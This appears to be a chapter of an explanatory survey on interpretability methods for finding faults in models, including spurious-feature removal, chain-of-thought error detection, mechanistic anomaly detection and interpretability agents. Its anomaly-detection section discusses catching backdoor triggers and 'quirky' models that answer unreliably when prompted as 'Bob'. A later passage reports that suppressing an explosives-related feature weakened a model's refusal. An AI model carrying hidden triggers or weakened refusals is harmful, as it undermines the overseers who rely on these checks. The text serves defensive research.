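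An employer who sorts job applications will usually not want a classifier that uses "she" as evidence for "nurse", however accurate the inference is. The simple rule might still allow it. The inference may be accurate for the people the system deals with, and gender may even be a cause of profession, because it affects which jobs people are encouraged to take or kept out of.

The rule also can't distinguish the pavement from the snow, since wet pavements don't cause rain and snow doesn't cause wolves. The two cases differ in how people use the inference. A forecaster shouldn't rely on wet pavement in a street that the council washes every morning, but a camera system could reasonably rely on snow to identify wolves at a site where only wolves come in winter. A standard of correctness therefore has to specify the question the system must answer, the conditions it will work under, and sometimes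 the information it may not use.

### SHIFT: a person marks the irrelevant features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a method called SHIFT on an extreme version of the gender case. They used short professional biographies from a data set that records each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier could label every training biography correctly using either profession or gender, so the labels don't determine which one it should use. They evaluated the result on a second set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

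The researchers took two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and on top of each they trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and chooses "professor" or "nurse". SHIFT then has four steps:

1. To find the circuit, a program estimates how the classifier's error would change if each sparse autoencoder feature were zero. It keeps the features with the largest average effects, which were 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
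2. A person looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the words that the feature makes more likely, and marks the features that have nothing to do with the task.
3. The program sets the marked features to zero.
4. Optionally, the program retrains the linear classifier on the same confounded biographies.

The first step estimates these effects from derivatives, as attribution graphs do. If a feature has the value a and m is the error, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability of the right label, then

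estimated effect = (average of ∂m/∂a between 0 and a) × (0 − a).

The program averages the derivative over ten points, because a single one can be misleading when m doesn't change in a straight line.

The researchers marked 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46 as irrelevant. One of these features promotes words associated with women in women's biographies. The table gives accuracies on the balanced set, in per cent. "Gender" is how often the output matches the person's gender, so 50% means the output carries no information about gender. "Worst group" is the accuracy on the one of the four groups where the classifier is least accurate.

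| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Marked features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Marked features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
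| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The original classifiers mostly sorted people by gender. Removing the marked features and retraining the linear classifier made them perform about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, even though the retraining data included only male professors and female nurses.

The researchers also used the balanced set's labels to choose which features to remove. Profession accuracy was the same as with human judgements for Pythia and somewhat higher for Gemma, at 80.8% before retraining. Using the labels to choose individual neurons to remove worked much worse, because the neurons that carried the most information about gender also helped to identify the profession.

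These results are impressive, but the task was easier than most. The people who marked the features had also built the data set, so they knew that gender was the confounder. Only the linear classifier had learned from the confounded biographies, so the shortcut lay in how it used features that the language model already had. SHIFT also can't show a person anything that the sparse autoencoders fail to capture, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently. Setting a feature to zero may not have a lasting effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that this depends on the family of sparse autoencoders.

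### Replacing the person with a language model

Marking features by hand is slow, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead. For each feature, the prompt contained the five passages that activated the feature most, the five words the feature promoted most, and four worked examples. Claude then scored from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or profession.

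The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and revised the prompt where the model disagreed with them. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. After the revisions, κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If both raters called half of the features related, these values would mean that they agreed on 72% and 79% of them. Agreement on new features could be lower, because the researchers seem to have used the same 60 examples to improve the prompt and to measure the result.

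The model's typical mistake was to miss a relation that existed. This matters for SHIFT because the program removes a feature that the judge wrongly labels as unrelated to profession, even if the classifier needs it.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to compare sparse autoencoders rather than to repair classifiers. They scored each autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

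The table's Pythia results without retraining would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Scores with and without the language model's judgements correlated at 0.81, so *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark, leaves the judge out. It trains a probe on the gender labels and removes the features that contribute most to that probe. This is faster, cheaper and good enough for ranking autoencoders, but it works only if somebody has already identified gender as the problem and labelled it.

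*SteerRM* (2026) also fixes the standard in advance. It concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and may prefer certain kinds of formatting. Its designers decided that formatting shouldn't affect the score, so the method generates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them.

Better statistics don't provide a standard for what counts as a fault either. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compared 512 features with artificial copies that had similar correlations with each other but no link to the label. In a single run on one small model, the method selected 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. On the confounded biographies, a test of this kind should select gender features, since they really are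 related to the label.

### UNMASK: proposing and testing shortcuts automatically

SHIFT starts from a network's features and picks out the irrelevant ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from the training texts instead. Its main example is a task in which a classifier must decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had found that classifiers often treat shared words as a sign of implication and words like "never" as a sign of contradiction.

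The language model GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface cues for this task. It wrote each cue as a short piece of code that checks any text for a feature, such as a negation in the second sentence, and returns true or false. After duplicates and faulty code were removed, 172 cues were left. The program then tested whether each cue was associated with a label, repeated the test on data it had held back, and selected the ten highest-scoring cues.

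The next step is to check whether the classifier uses the cue, since an association in the data doesn't show this. The check uses counter-evidence, meaning examples in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. If a classifier relies on negation, it should predict "contradiction" unusually often for pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction. All ten cues passed this screen for both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa.

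The last test uses counterfactual texts. Suppose the first sentence is "The museum opens on Mondays" and the second is "The museum is never open on Mondays". Changing the second to "The museum is closed on Mondays" removes the cue, the negation, but keeps the contradiction. GPT-4o writes such edits, code checks that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label has not changed. A cue counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of its usual label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

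This test confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing the cue of more than two shared words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "implies" by 15 points. The cue with the strongest association in the data, an "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with a "never" or "no" in the second, failed for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that classifiers don't use every strong correlation in their training data. But the test had only 27 edited pairs for this cue, and the reported average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the cues it confirmed for BERT, so the cue might well have passed with more pairs.

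The control cues were sentiment words such as "terrible" in two sets of film reviews. These words are strongly associated with the label, but they express what the classifier is supposed to detect. The test confirmed none of the cues it could check, five in one set and eight in the other. A person also reviewed 100 edits from the other tasks and found that 94 had kept the right label.

The whole process costs about $10 in language model fees and needs no human labels beyond those in the training data. People still supply the standards of correctness. In the prompt, they describe the task and ask GPT-4o to look for superficial patterns that correlate with the labels but that the task does not logically require. GPT-4o then applies this general standard to particular cues. The counterfactual test adds a second standard, that a prediction should stay the same if the right answer does.

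The second standard suits tasks in which the text alone determines the answer, but not the wet pavement example. If somebody dries the pavement while it is still raining, a sensible observer who can see only the pavement will think rain less likely, and the test would count this inference as a fault.

Applying the standard can be difficult even with texts. On a set of online comments that classifiers must label toxic or harmless, the test confirmed all ten selected cues. Several were mentions of religious or ethnic groups, which should not make a comment toxic. Another was insults such as "idiot". Removing these had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points for BERT. That drop is correct if removing the insult made the comment harmless, but if the edited comment is still toxic, the classifier relies too much on particular words. The results don't show which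 is the case, because the human review included only five edits for each cue and the edits often removed several cues at once.

Retraining with groups defined by the confirmed cues raised BERT's accuracy on the group of comments where it was least accurate from 59.0% to 71.8%, so at least some of the cues mattered. But UNMASK can find only cues that can be written as a yes-or-no test on the text. Ravuru and Srivastava name topic and style among the shortcuts it can't detect.

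### Shortcuts that no single layer explains

Tsoy and Konstantinov found that testing a network's parts one at a time can fail to locate a shortcut, even when the network is known to use one. In one experiment, they added handwritten digits to the corners of photographs, so that the digit nearly always revealed what the photograph showed. On test photographs with uninformative digits, an image network called ResNet-18 had an error rate of 25.3% after training with the revealing digits and 4.3% after training with uninformative ones.

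They divided the network into six blocks of layers and trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from the clean pictures and the others from the skewed ones. When only one block learned from clean pictures, up to 66% of the extra error disappeared, depending on the block. The reductions for the six blocks added up to about 144%, so they overlapped. When only one block learned from skewed pictures, it produced at most 5% of the extra error, and the six blocks' shares added up to about 11%.

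A detector looking for one block that produces the shortcut by itself would therefore find almost nothing. One that looks for blocks whose correction helps would find several, but it couldn't add up their effects. In the three other architectures, no single block accounted for the whole shortcut either. When the researchers added blocks cumulatively, starting from the input, they found that earlier blocks mostly picked up the misleading cue, while later ones mostly lost the information that would have been useful without that cue.

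A search therefore has to test groups of parts together. This is easy for six blocks, which form only 63 groups, but the 67 features in Pythia's circuit form more than 10²⁰. SHIFT avoids the problem by removing all the marked features at once. UNMASK avoids it by changing the text, which doesn't require locating the shortcut in the network.

The result comes from image networks and large blocks, and the pattern varied with the data and the architecture. A shortcut spread over many layers might still involve only a few features in each.

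### Can several environments supply the standard?

Marks and colleagues point out that most methods for removing shortcuts need some data in which the unintended cue predicts the label less well than the intended one. Such data can come from several environments, such as different hospitals or years. This suggests that a system should rely only on relations that stay the same in every environment, a standard researchers call invariance. A program could apply this standard without knowing the shortcut in advance.

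This approach works well in the warehouse example. Suppose one warehouse has a busier dock than another but is otherwise identical. The fall rate on each kind of shelf then differs between the two, as it did when trade picked up, but in both warehouses 70% of packages that arrive in busy periods fall. A program that compares the two can keep the dependency on the dock and reject the one on shelf colour without moving any packages, if someone has recorded how busy the dock was.

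But the environments have to differ in the right way. A second warehouse with an equally busy dock would not help, and neither would biographies from a hundred towns if every professor in them was a man and every nurse a woman. The people who choose the environments also set part of the standard, because they decide which changes the system should be able to cope with.

An invariance test can also reject sound inferences. In a town where it rains on only 2% of mornings, the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049) = 0.28, compared with 0.83 in the first town. This probability differs even though rain wets pavements in the same way in both towns. A better program would check whether P(wet | rain) stays the same and then adjust for how often it rains, but this requires information that rain causes wet pavements and not the reverse.

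Some unwanted relations are stable. If nine out of ten nurses are women in every region, gender predicts the profession equally well everywhere. A program that looks for invariance will accept this relation, so an employer who doesn't want the classifier to use gender has to specify that.

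## Locating the step at which a computation went wrong

A classifier that tells nurses from professors by their gender has a standing fault, because the dependency is part of the model and can affect every biography it sorts. A model can also fail on one occasion and get similar problems right. For example, the language model Llama 3.1 8B had to evaluate 7*((5+9)+7). Like many language models, it wrote out its working before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought:

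1. 5 + 9 = 14
2. 7 * 14 = 98
3. 98 + 7 = 105

The right answer is 7 * 21 = 147. Llama solves about 95% of expressions with three operators, so it doesn't always multiply too early. Step 2 is the first wrong step. The sum in step 3 is correct, but it starts from the wrong number.

People often disagree about the steps that follow a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) report the case above in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Four of them labelled about 700 steps of such working as right or wrong, with at least two people labelling each step. They agreed on 87.3% of steps, and most disagreements concerned steps after an earlier error. The team therefore cut off each chain of thought after its first wrong step for their experiments.

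### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, wanted to recognise wrong steps from the model's internal computation. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Replace part of each layer of the model with a transcoder.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step of the working.
3. Summarise each graph in a fixed list of numbers.
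4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the activations at each word separately. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using sparse features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Each of CRV's transcoders has 131,072 features and sets all but the 128 most active to zero at each word.

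The program then traces influence backwards from the model's output at the last word of the step, producing a graph. The graph contains input words, active features and possible next words, connected by arrows that show the estimated influence of one on another. It describes the modified model, which only approximates the original. It may also be affected by the instability that Li found in graphs built with TopK autoencoders.

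The program removes the least influential parts of the graph, then computes statistics including the number of active features, their average and highest activations, the layers they are in, how densely they are connected, and the uncertainty of the model's next-word prediction. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics on activation and influence worsened fault detection the most, and leaving out those on the graph's shape worsened it the least.

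The researchers used three tasks: Boolean expressions with "and", "or" and "not", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was right. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, a program also checked each step, and the researchers kept only the steps where the two verdicts matched.

The main performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. In the table, rows show the classifier's training task and columns show its test task.

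| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best method other than CRV | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

CRV beat every other method on all three tasks when it was trained and tested on the same task. The strongest competitors used only the model's output probabilities or scores. Probes on the model's average activations stayed below 57 on every task, so CRV's graphs contain information that these simple probes didn't capture.

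But the classifier transferred poorly. When trained on one task and tested on another, it did worse than the best competing method in five of six cases, and worse than guessing in two. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this for arithmetic and GSM8K, but that requires labelled errors from each task. CRV works best on arithmetic, where a calculator can also check the steps.

The classifier might partly recognise difficult steps, whether or not the model gets them right. When the researchers built the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified, the AUROC was still 85.95 on arithmetic and 70.32 on GSM8K. Expression length can't be the whole explanation, because CRV kept its lead when the arithmetic problems compared had the same number of operators.

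### How often an alarm is real

AUROC doesn't show how often an alarm is real, because this also depends on how rare wrong steps are. Suppose somebody runs CRV on Boolean problems and sets the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong steps. At this threshold, CRV also raises an alarm for 79.17% of the right steps. In the data, 0.2% of steps are wrong, so among 100,000 steps there are

0.95 × 200 = 190 real alarms and 0.7917 × 99,800 ≈ 79,012 false ones.

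About one alarm in 417 is therefore real. Somebody who picked steps at random would find a wrong one in every 500, so the alarm adds very little. The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

| Task | Wrong steps | Right steps that raise an alarm | Real alarms | Wrong steps among random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 79.17% | 1 in 417 | 1 in 500 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 37.09% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 83 |
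| GSM8K | 6.6% | 79.61% | 1 in 13 | 1 in 15 |

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Averaged over all levels of recall (the share of errors caught), about 29% of alarms are real errors on arithmetic, 14% on GSM8K and 1% on Boolean problems. CRV could therefore be useful for finding some arithmetic errors, but not for finding nearly all of them.

The Boolean figure is also imprecise. Zhao and colleagues' test set, a fifth of their data, contains only about 50 wrong Boolean steps, so the threshold depends on the two or three hardest to detect. When they trained the transcoders further on chat data, the false-positive rate at the same recall was 66.82%.

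Wrong steps are probably more common in practice than in this data set. Llama gave roughly 3,900 wrong answers to Boolean problems with five or more operators, but the data contain only about 250 wrong Boolean steps, partly because the researchers dropped every step on which the judge and the program disagreed. If 2% of steps were wrong and the false-positive rate stayed the same, about one alarm in 42 would be real.

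A plot of the graph statistics suggests why there are so many false alarms. The wrong steps lie inside the region that right steps occupy, and Zhao and colleagues describe many errors as computational "near misses". Some right steps lie in a region with no wrong ones, so the statistics may be better at recognizing some right steps than at identifying the wrong ones.

### Suppressing a multiplication feature

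CRV correctly flagged step 2 of Llama's solution to 7*((5+9)+7), where Llama multiplied too early. The classifier had given weight to an unusually high activation in a late layer, and the researchers traced this to a single feature in the last layer strongly associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the error and set this feature to zero. Llama then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 * 21 = 147.

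In another case, the model had to evaluate (-(5+(4*9))). It correctly reached 41 but then computed −1 − 41 = −42. The classifier's statistics suggested that the multiplication signal was weak, so the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, and the model computed −1 * 41 = −41.

These interventions show that the features affect what the model writes next, but not why the multiplication feature was too active in the first case. Because a feature in the last layer is close to the output, suppressing it may work much like preventing the model from writing "multiply", and the mistake may originate in earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues present both repairs as case studies and give no success rate. A person also had to interpret the features and decide which way to change them.

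### Did the output arise for the usual reason?

CRV must be trained on labelled errors, which may not exist for a new task or a new kind of failure. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only trusted examples, in which the model produced its output in an acceptable way. It tests whether a new output arose for the same reason as the trusted ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, proposed this approach. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The vault holds a diamond, and in all the trusted examples the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber replaces it with a perfect fake between two frames, the model still predicts an image of a diamond, but for a different reason. A detector that compares the reason for each prediction with the normal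 one could flag this prediction even if it had never been given an example of a theft.

Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x. On the trusted data, f varies around its average E[f], and an explanation accounts for this variation. For a new input x*, the detector measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for.

Suppose a network forecasts falls in the warehouse from its internal record of whether the dock is busy. It normally forecasts 0.7 when the dock is busy and 0.1 when it is quiet, for an average of 0.4. For a new package, it forecasts 0.7, which is 0.3 above the average. If the network has recorded the dock as busy, that record explains the whole difference. If it has recorded the dock as quiet, it would normally forecast 0.1, so something else has raised the forecast by 0.6.

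Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas the task here is to detect when a model processes an input in an unusual way. A model may process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. ARC also distinguishes this task from inspecting a model "at rest". If an attacker has trained a model to misbehave when it receives a secret trigger, ARC expects that recognising the attack when the trigger arrives is much easier than finding the hidden behaviour without seeing the trigger.

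The method is less suited to long-standing faults that also affect the trusted examples. If a network has always used shelf colour to forecast falls, then shelf colour is its normal reason, and the detector won't flag it. The people who choose the trusted examples have to know that the network produced the outputs in the right way, which correct outputs alone don't guarantee.

### Harmless anomalies and the current state of the method

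An unusual computation can be harmless. Suppose a model worked out every product in the trusted examples digit by digit, and then it answers 12 × 12 from memory. The mechanism is new, but the answer, 144, is correct. In an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) lists the relation between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour among the core problems of the approach. Somebody can investigate each alarm and add the harmless cases to the trusted set, but this requires a standard for what is harmless and brings back the human work that the method was supposed to save.

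No general method exists for finding the explanations that ARC's proposal requires, so experiments have used simpler substitutes. The research group EleutherAI tested detectors on "quirky" language models. Its *MAD research update* explains that these models learned to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The detector has to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart without labels. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so even a perfect detector of Bob-like behaviour would flag some correct outputs.

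EleutherAI based several detectors on estimates of how much internal components influence the output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat simpler detectors that use only activations. Judging inputs in batches worked better than judging them one at a time, but it makes identifying the input on which the model failed harder.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* also reports that, on tasks other than arithmetic, detection was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although both models had learned the quirky behaviour. The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts explained much of the difference. The detectors may therefore have responded to how differently a model represents the two kinds of prompt rather than to how it computes the answers.

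Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the method may be useful in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

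ARC has concentrated on the theory of explanations. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by one of its researchers, describes a move to simple networks with random weights. In June 2026, an ARC researcher described a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure before one occurs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%, and writes that there is currently no way to tell from a model's activations that something has gone wrong. The CRV results show that this claim is too strong for some narrow tasks, but they don't provide a general method.

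### Changing one step and running the rest again

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine. Its trace is the log of these steps. If the agent fails, a program can change one step, rerun the later steps and check whether the agent now succeeds. This method intervenes on the trace, so it needs no access to the model's activations.

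Reading the log alone often isn't enough to identify the step that caused a failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, Who&When, on which leading language models identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of failures. The paper's method uses a language model to generate three small corrections to each candidate step, then tests them. A step gets a Causal Responsibility Score of 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

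The score doesn't always distinguish the first wrong step from the others. In the working for 7*((5+9)+7), replacing step 3 with 7 * 21 = 147 would repair the answer, although step 3 only continued an earlier mistake. Even step 1, which was correct, could score 1 if its replacement contained both 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 + 7 = 21. Asking for small corrections makes this less likely, and Bonagiri and colleagues report that most repaired traces had only one or two steps that scored 1.

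Chance can also produce a score of 1. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of runs from a certain step onwards without any correction. If the later steps involve fresh random choices each time, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Rerunning the agent several times from the unchanged step would show how much of the apparent effect is due to chance, but the score doesn't include this comparison.

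Bonagiri and colleagues tested CausalFlow on school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP), difficult questions that require web searches (SealQA Hard) and medical research on the web (MedBrowseComp). They compared it with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. The table shows the share of failures that each method repaired.

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
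|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 3.8% | 6.7% |

In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. It lost clearly on Python programs, where the other methods made larger changes. (The passes and failures listed for CausalFlow on MBPP also add up to 1,011, although the table in the paper gives a total of 947 problems.)

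Some of these repairs are only predicted to succeed. A program ran the corrected code on MBPP, but on the two web benchmarks a language model predicted whether the changed trace would succeed. The paper's main text says that GSM8K repairs were also judged by a language model's prediction, while its appendix says that a program executed those traces. After checking 30 repairs on each web benchmark by hand, the researchers lowered the repair rates to 19.9% on SealQA Hard and 38.4% on MedBrowseComp.

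The language model that proposed the corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, but made little difference on GSM8K and raised the rate slightly on MBPP. For web searches, the reported rates are therefore weak evidence of how well CausalFlow would repair a failure when nobody knows the answer.

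On GSM8K, the detailed log that CausalFlow requires also caused failures. The agent solved 75.0% of problems when it had to record its steps in the required format and 88.1% when it answered freely. After the repairs, its accuracy returned to 88.1%.

### Errors that lead to other errors

A failed trace can contain several errors, some of which lead to others. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, build a graph of these dependencies from annotated traces. Its nodes are types of error, such as badly formatted output or losing track of the context. They first look for pairs in which error A usually comes before error B and makes B more likely. The strength of a pair is

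w = √(Prec × ΔPR),

where Prec is the share of traces in which A comes first, among those that contain both at different steps, and ΔPR is the difference in how often B occurs with and without A. If A comes first in 90% of these traces, and B occurs in 60% of traces with A and 20% of those without, then w = √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

This is still only a correlation, because a hard task could cause both error A and error B. Hou and colleagues therefore test some of the arrows by intervention. A language model rewrites the step where A occurred, and the agent redoes its reasoning from that point. One language model judge checks that A is gone, and another checks whether B still occurs. If B disappears in enough traces, the arrow from A to B counts as validated. One validated arrow leads from formatting errors to problems with handling context.

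The tool outputs stay as they were in the original trace. This isolates the effect that passes through the agent's reasoning, but it leaves out cases where a better search query would have returned better results. The calculation also compares the repaired run with the original trace rather than with a rerun that lacks the repair, so some errors may have disappeared by chance.

To diagnose a trace, a language model reads it together with the graph and lists the errors it finds. It then uses the graph to check the trace again for errors likely to follow from these. Few traces were available for the interventions, so the graph used here also includes strong correlations that no intervention has confirmed.

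The researchers tested EDGE on TRAIL, where people had marked the type and location of each error. They used F1 to measure how well it named the errors. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors reported. On TRAIL's general assistant tasks, F1 rose with EDGE for seven of eight models or model families. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 33.5% to 42.1%, but accuracy in locating the errors fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. On programming tasks, no model in the main comparison got both the type and location right more than about 2% of the time with EDGE.

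These graphs drew on all the annotated traces, including the ones used for testing. When Hou and colleagues held back some traces, F1 on 25 unseen TRAIL traces still rose by 8.4 percentage points for one model and 2.4 for another. The numbers come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

On a second benchmark, MAST, the task is only to decide which of 13 types of error a trace contains. A program that always answered "no" would be right 69.5% of the time, more often than any model in the main comparison, with or without EDGE. But it would find no errors, so F1 is a better measure, and EDGE improved F1 for seven of the eight models. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that EDGE helps more with naming errors than with locating them, because its graph records which types of error occur together but not where in a trace they happen.

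## AI agents that look for faults in other models

In most of the methods so far, a program runs a test that a person designed. An interpretability agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that also decides what to test. It repeatedly proposes a hypothesis about another model, chooses an experiment, intervenes on the model or its input, and revises the hypothesis based on the result.

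In a system that only labels features, a program collects the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model reads them once and writes a description without testing it. If the strongest examples are all French posts about computer trouble, the description may mention the computer trouble but not the language. An agent could catch this mistake by writing French posts about cooking and checking whether the feature responds.

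*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) credits Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues with showing in 2024 that an agent can design its own experiments on a model. Their system, MAIA, studied neurons in image models by generating and editing pictures and observing how the neurons responded.

### How InterpAgent finds and explains features

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system in which a supervising agent coordinates two others. FeatureFinder looks for relevant features in a language model, and FeatureExplainer works out what activates them.

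Suppose a user asks for features related to Spanish. FeatureFinder then works as follows:

1. It runs the model on a set of labelled prompts, some of them in Spanish, and records how strongly each feature responds to each prompt.
2. It groups prompts that produce similar activations.
3. For each feature, it tests whether the activations are higher inside a group than outside it, with a correction for the large number of features tested.
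4. It discards features with small differences and ranks the others. A language model then screens them for relevance.

In a test on language families, the screening kept only 6 of 3,394 candidate features for Arabic and Hebrew, and 30 of 753 for the Germanic languages.

FeatureExplainer is an agent that takes one feature and a first guess about what activates it. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs the model on them, and scores the guess on seven measures. One is Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, in units of their standard deviation. For others, a language model judges how well the description fits the texts that activate the feature. The agent then revises the guess where it scored worst. If several guesses with different meanings score about equally well, it reports all of them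 and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

For one feature, the one-shot label was "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. The agent revised this to informal French in the same kinds of text, and Cohen's d rose from 0 to 2.53. Another revision also described informal French about technology and troubleshooting, but its d was −0.72. The two descriptions mean almost the same thing, so much of the difference probably comes from the particular test prompts the agent wrote.

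The main experiment compared the one-shot label with up to four revisions and recorded which ranked highest. A revision won for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that the loop improves the labels, but if all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would win 80% of the time, because four of the five are revisions. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won more often than the revision from any single round. A better test would compare the one-shot label with only the agent's final choice, on new prompts.

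InterpAgent can also intervene on a feature, but this step is optional and doesn't affect the ranking by default. In one example, the agent had identified a feature as representing Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. Given "Hello, my name is", the model normally continued with Michael from the University of Iowa, but when the researchers amplified the feature, the model continued with Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica. In a safety example, suppressing a direction related to explosives weakened the model's refusal of one dangerous request, but not its refusal of an unrelated one. Both are single demonstrations. For most features, the loop tests only what activates the feature, not what it does, so the loop alone can't show that the model relies on the wrong thing.

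One result can be checked against independent work by other researchers, who had spent about a day finding four neurons that help a small model close quotation marks in Python code. FeatureFinder found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so it doesn't distinguish between the prompt groups FeatureFinder was comparing.

The user still has to supply those groups. In a test with 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, grouping the prompts by their activations alone partly recovered the languages, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, the score was 0.02. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without labels to future work, but a fault detector would need it to find any fault that nobody has thought of.

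### Why agreement with published explanations can mislead

A common way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reproduces what human researchers found, as with the quotation-mark neurons. Haklay and colleagues did this on a larger scale with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it circuits from six published analyses, such as the one that lets GPT-2 Small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent had to explain what each component of the circuit does. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, which could include activation patching on prompts it wrote itself. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

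The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, but so did those of a one-shot system that received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run experiments. For several reasons, this comparison is weak evidence of how good the agent is.

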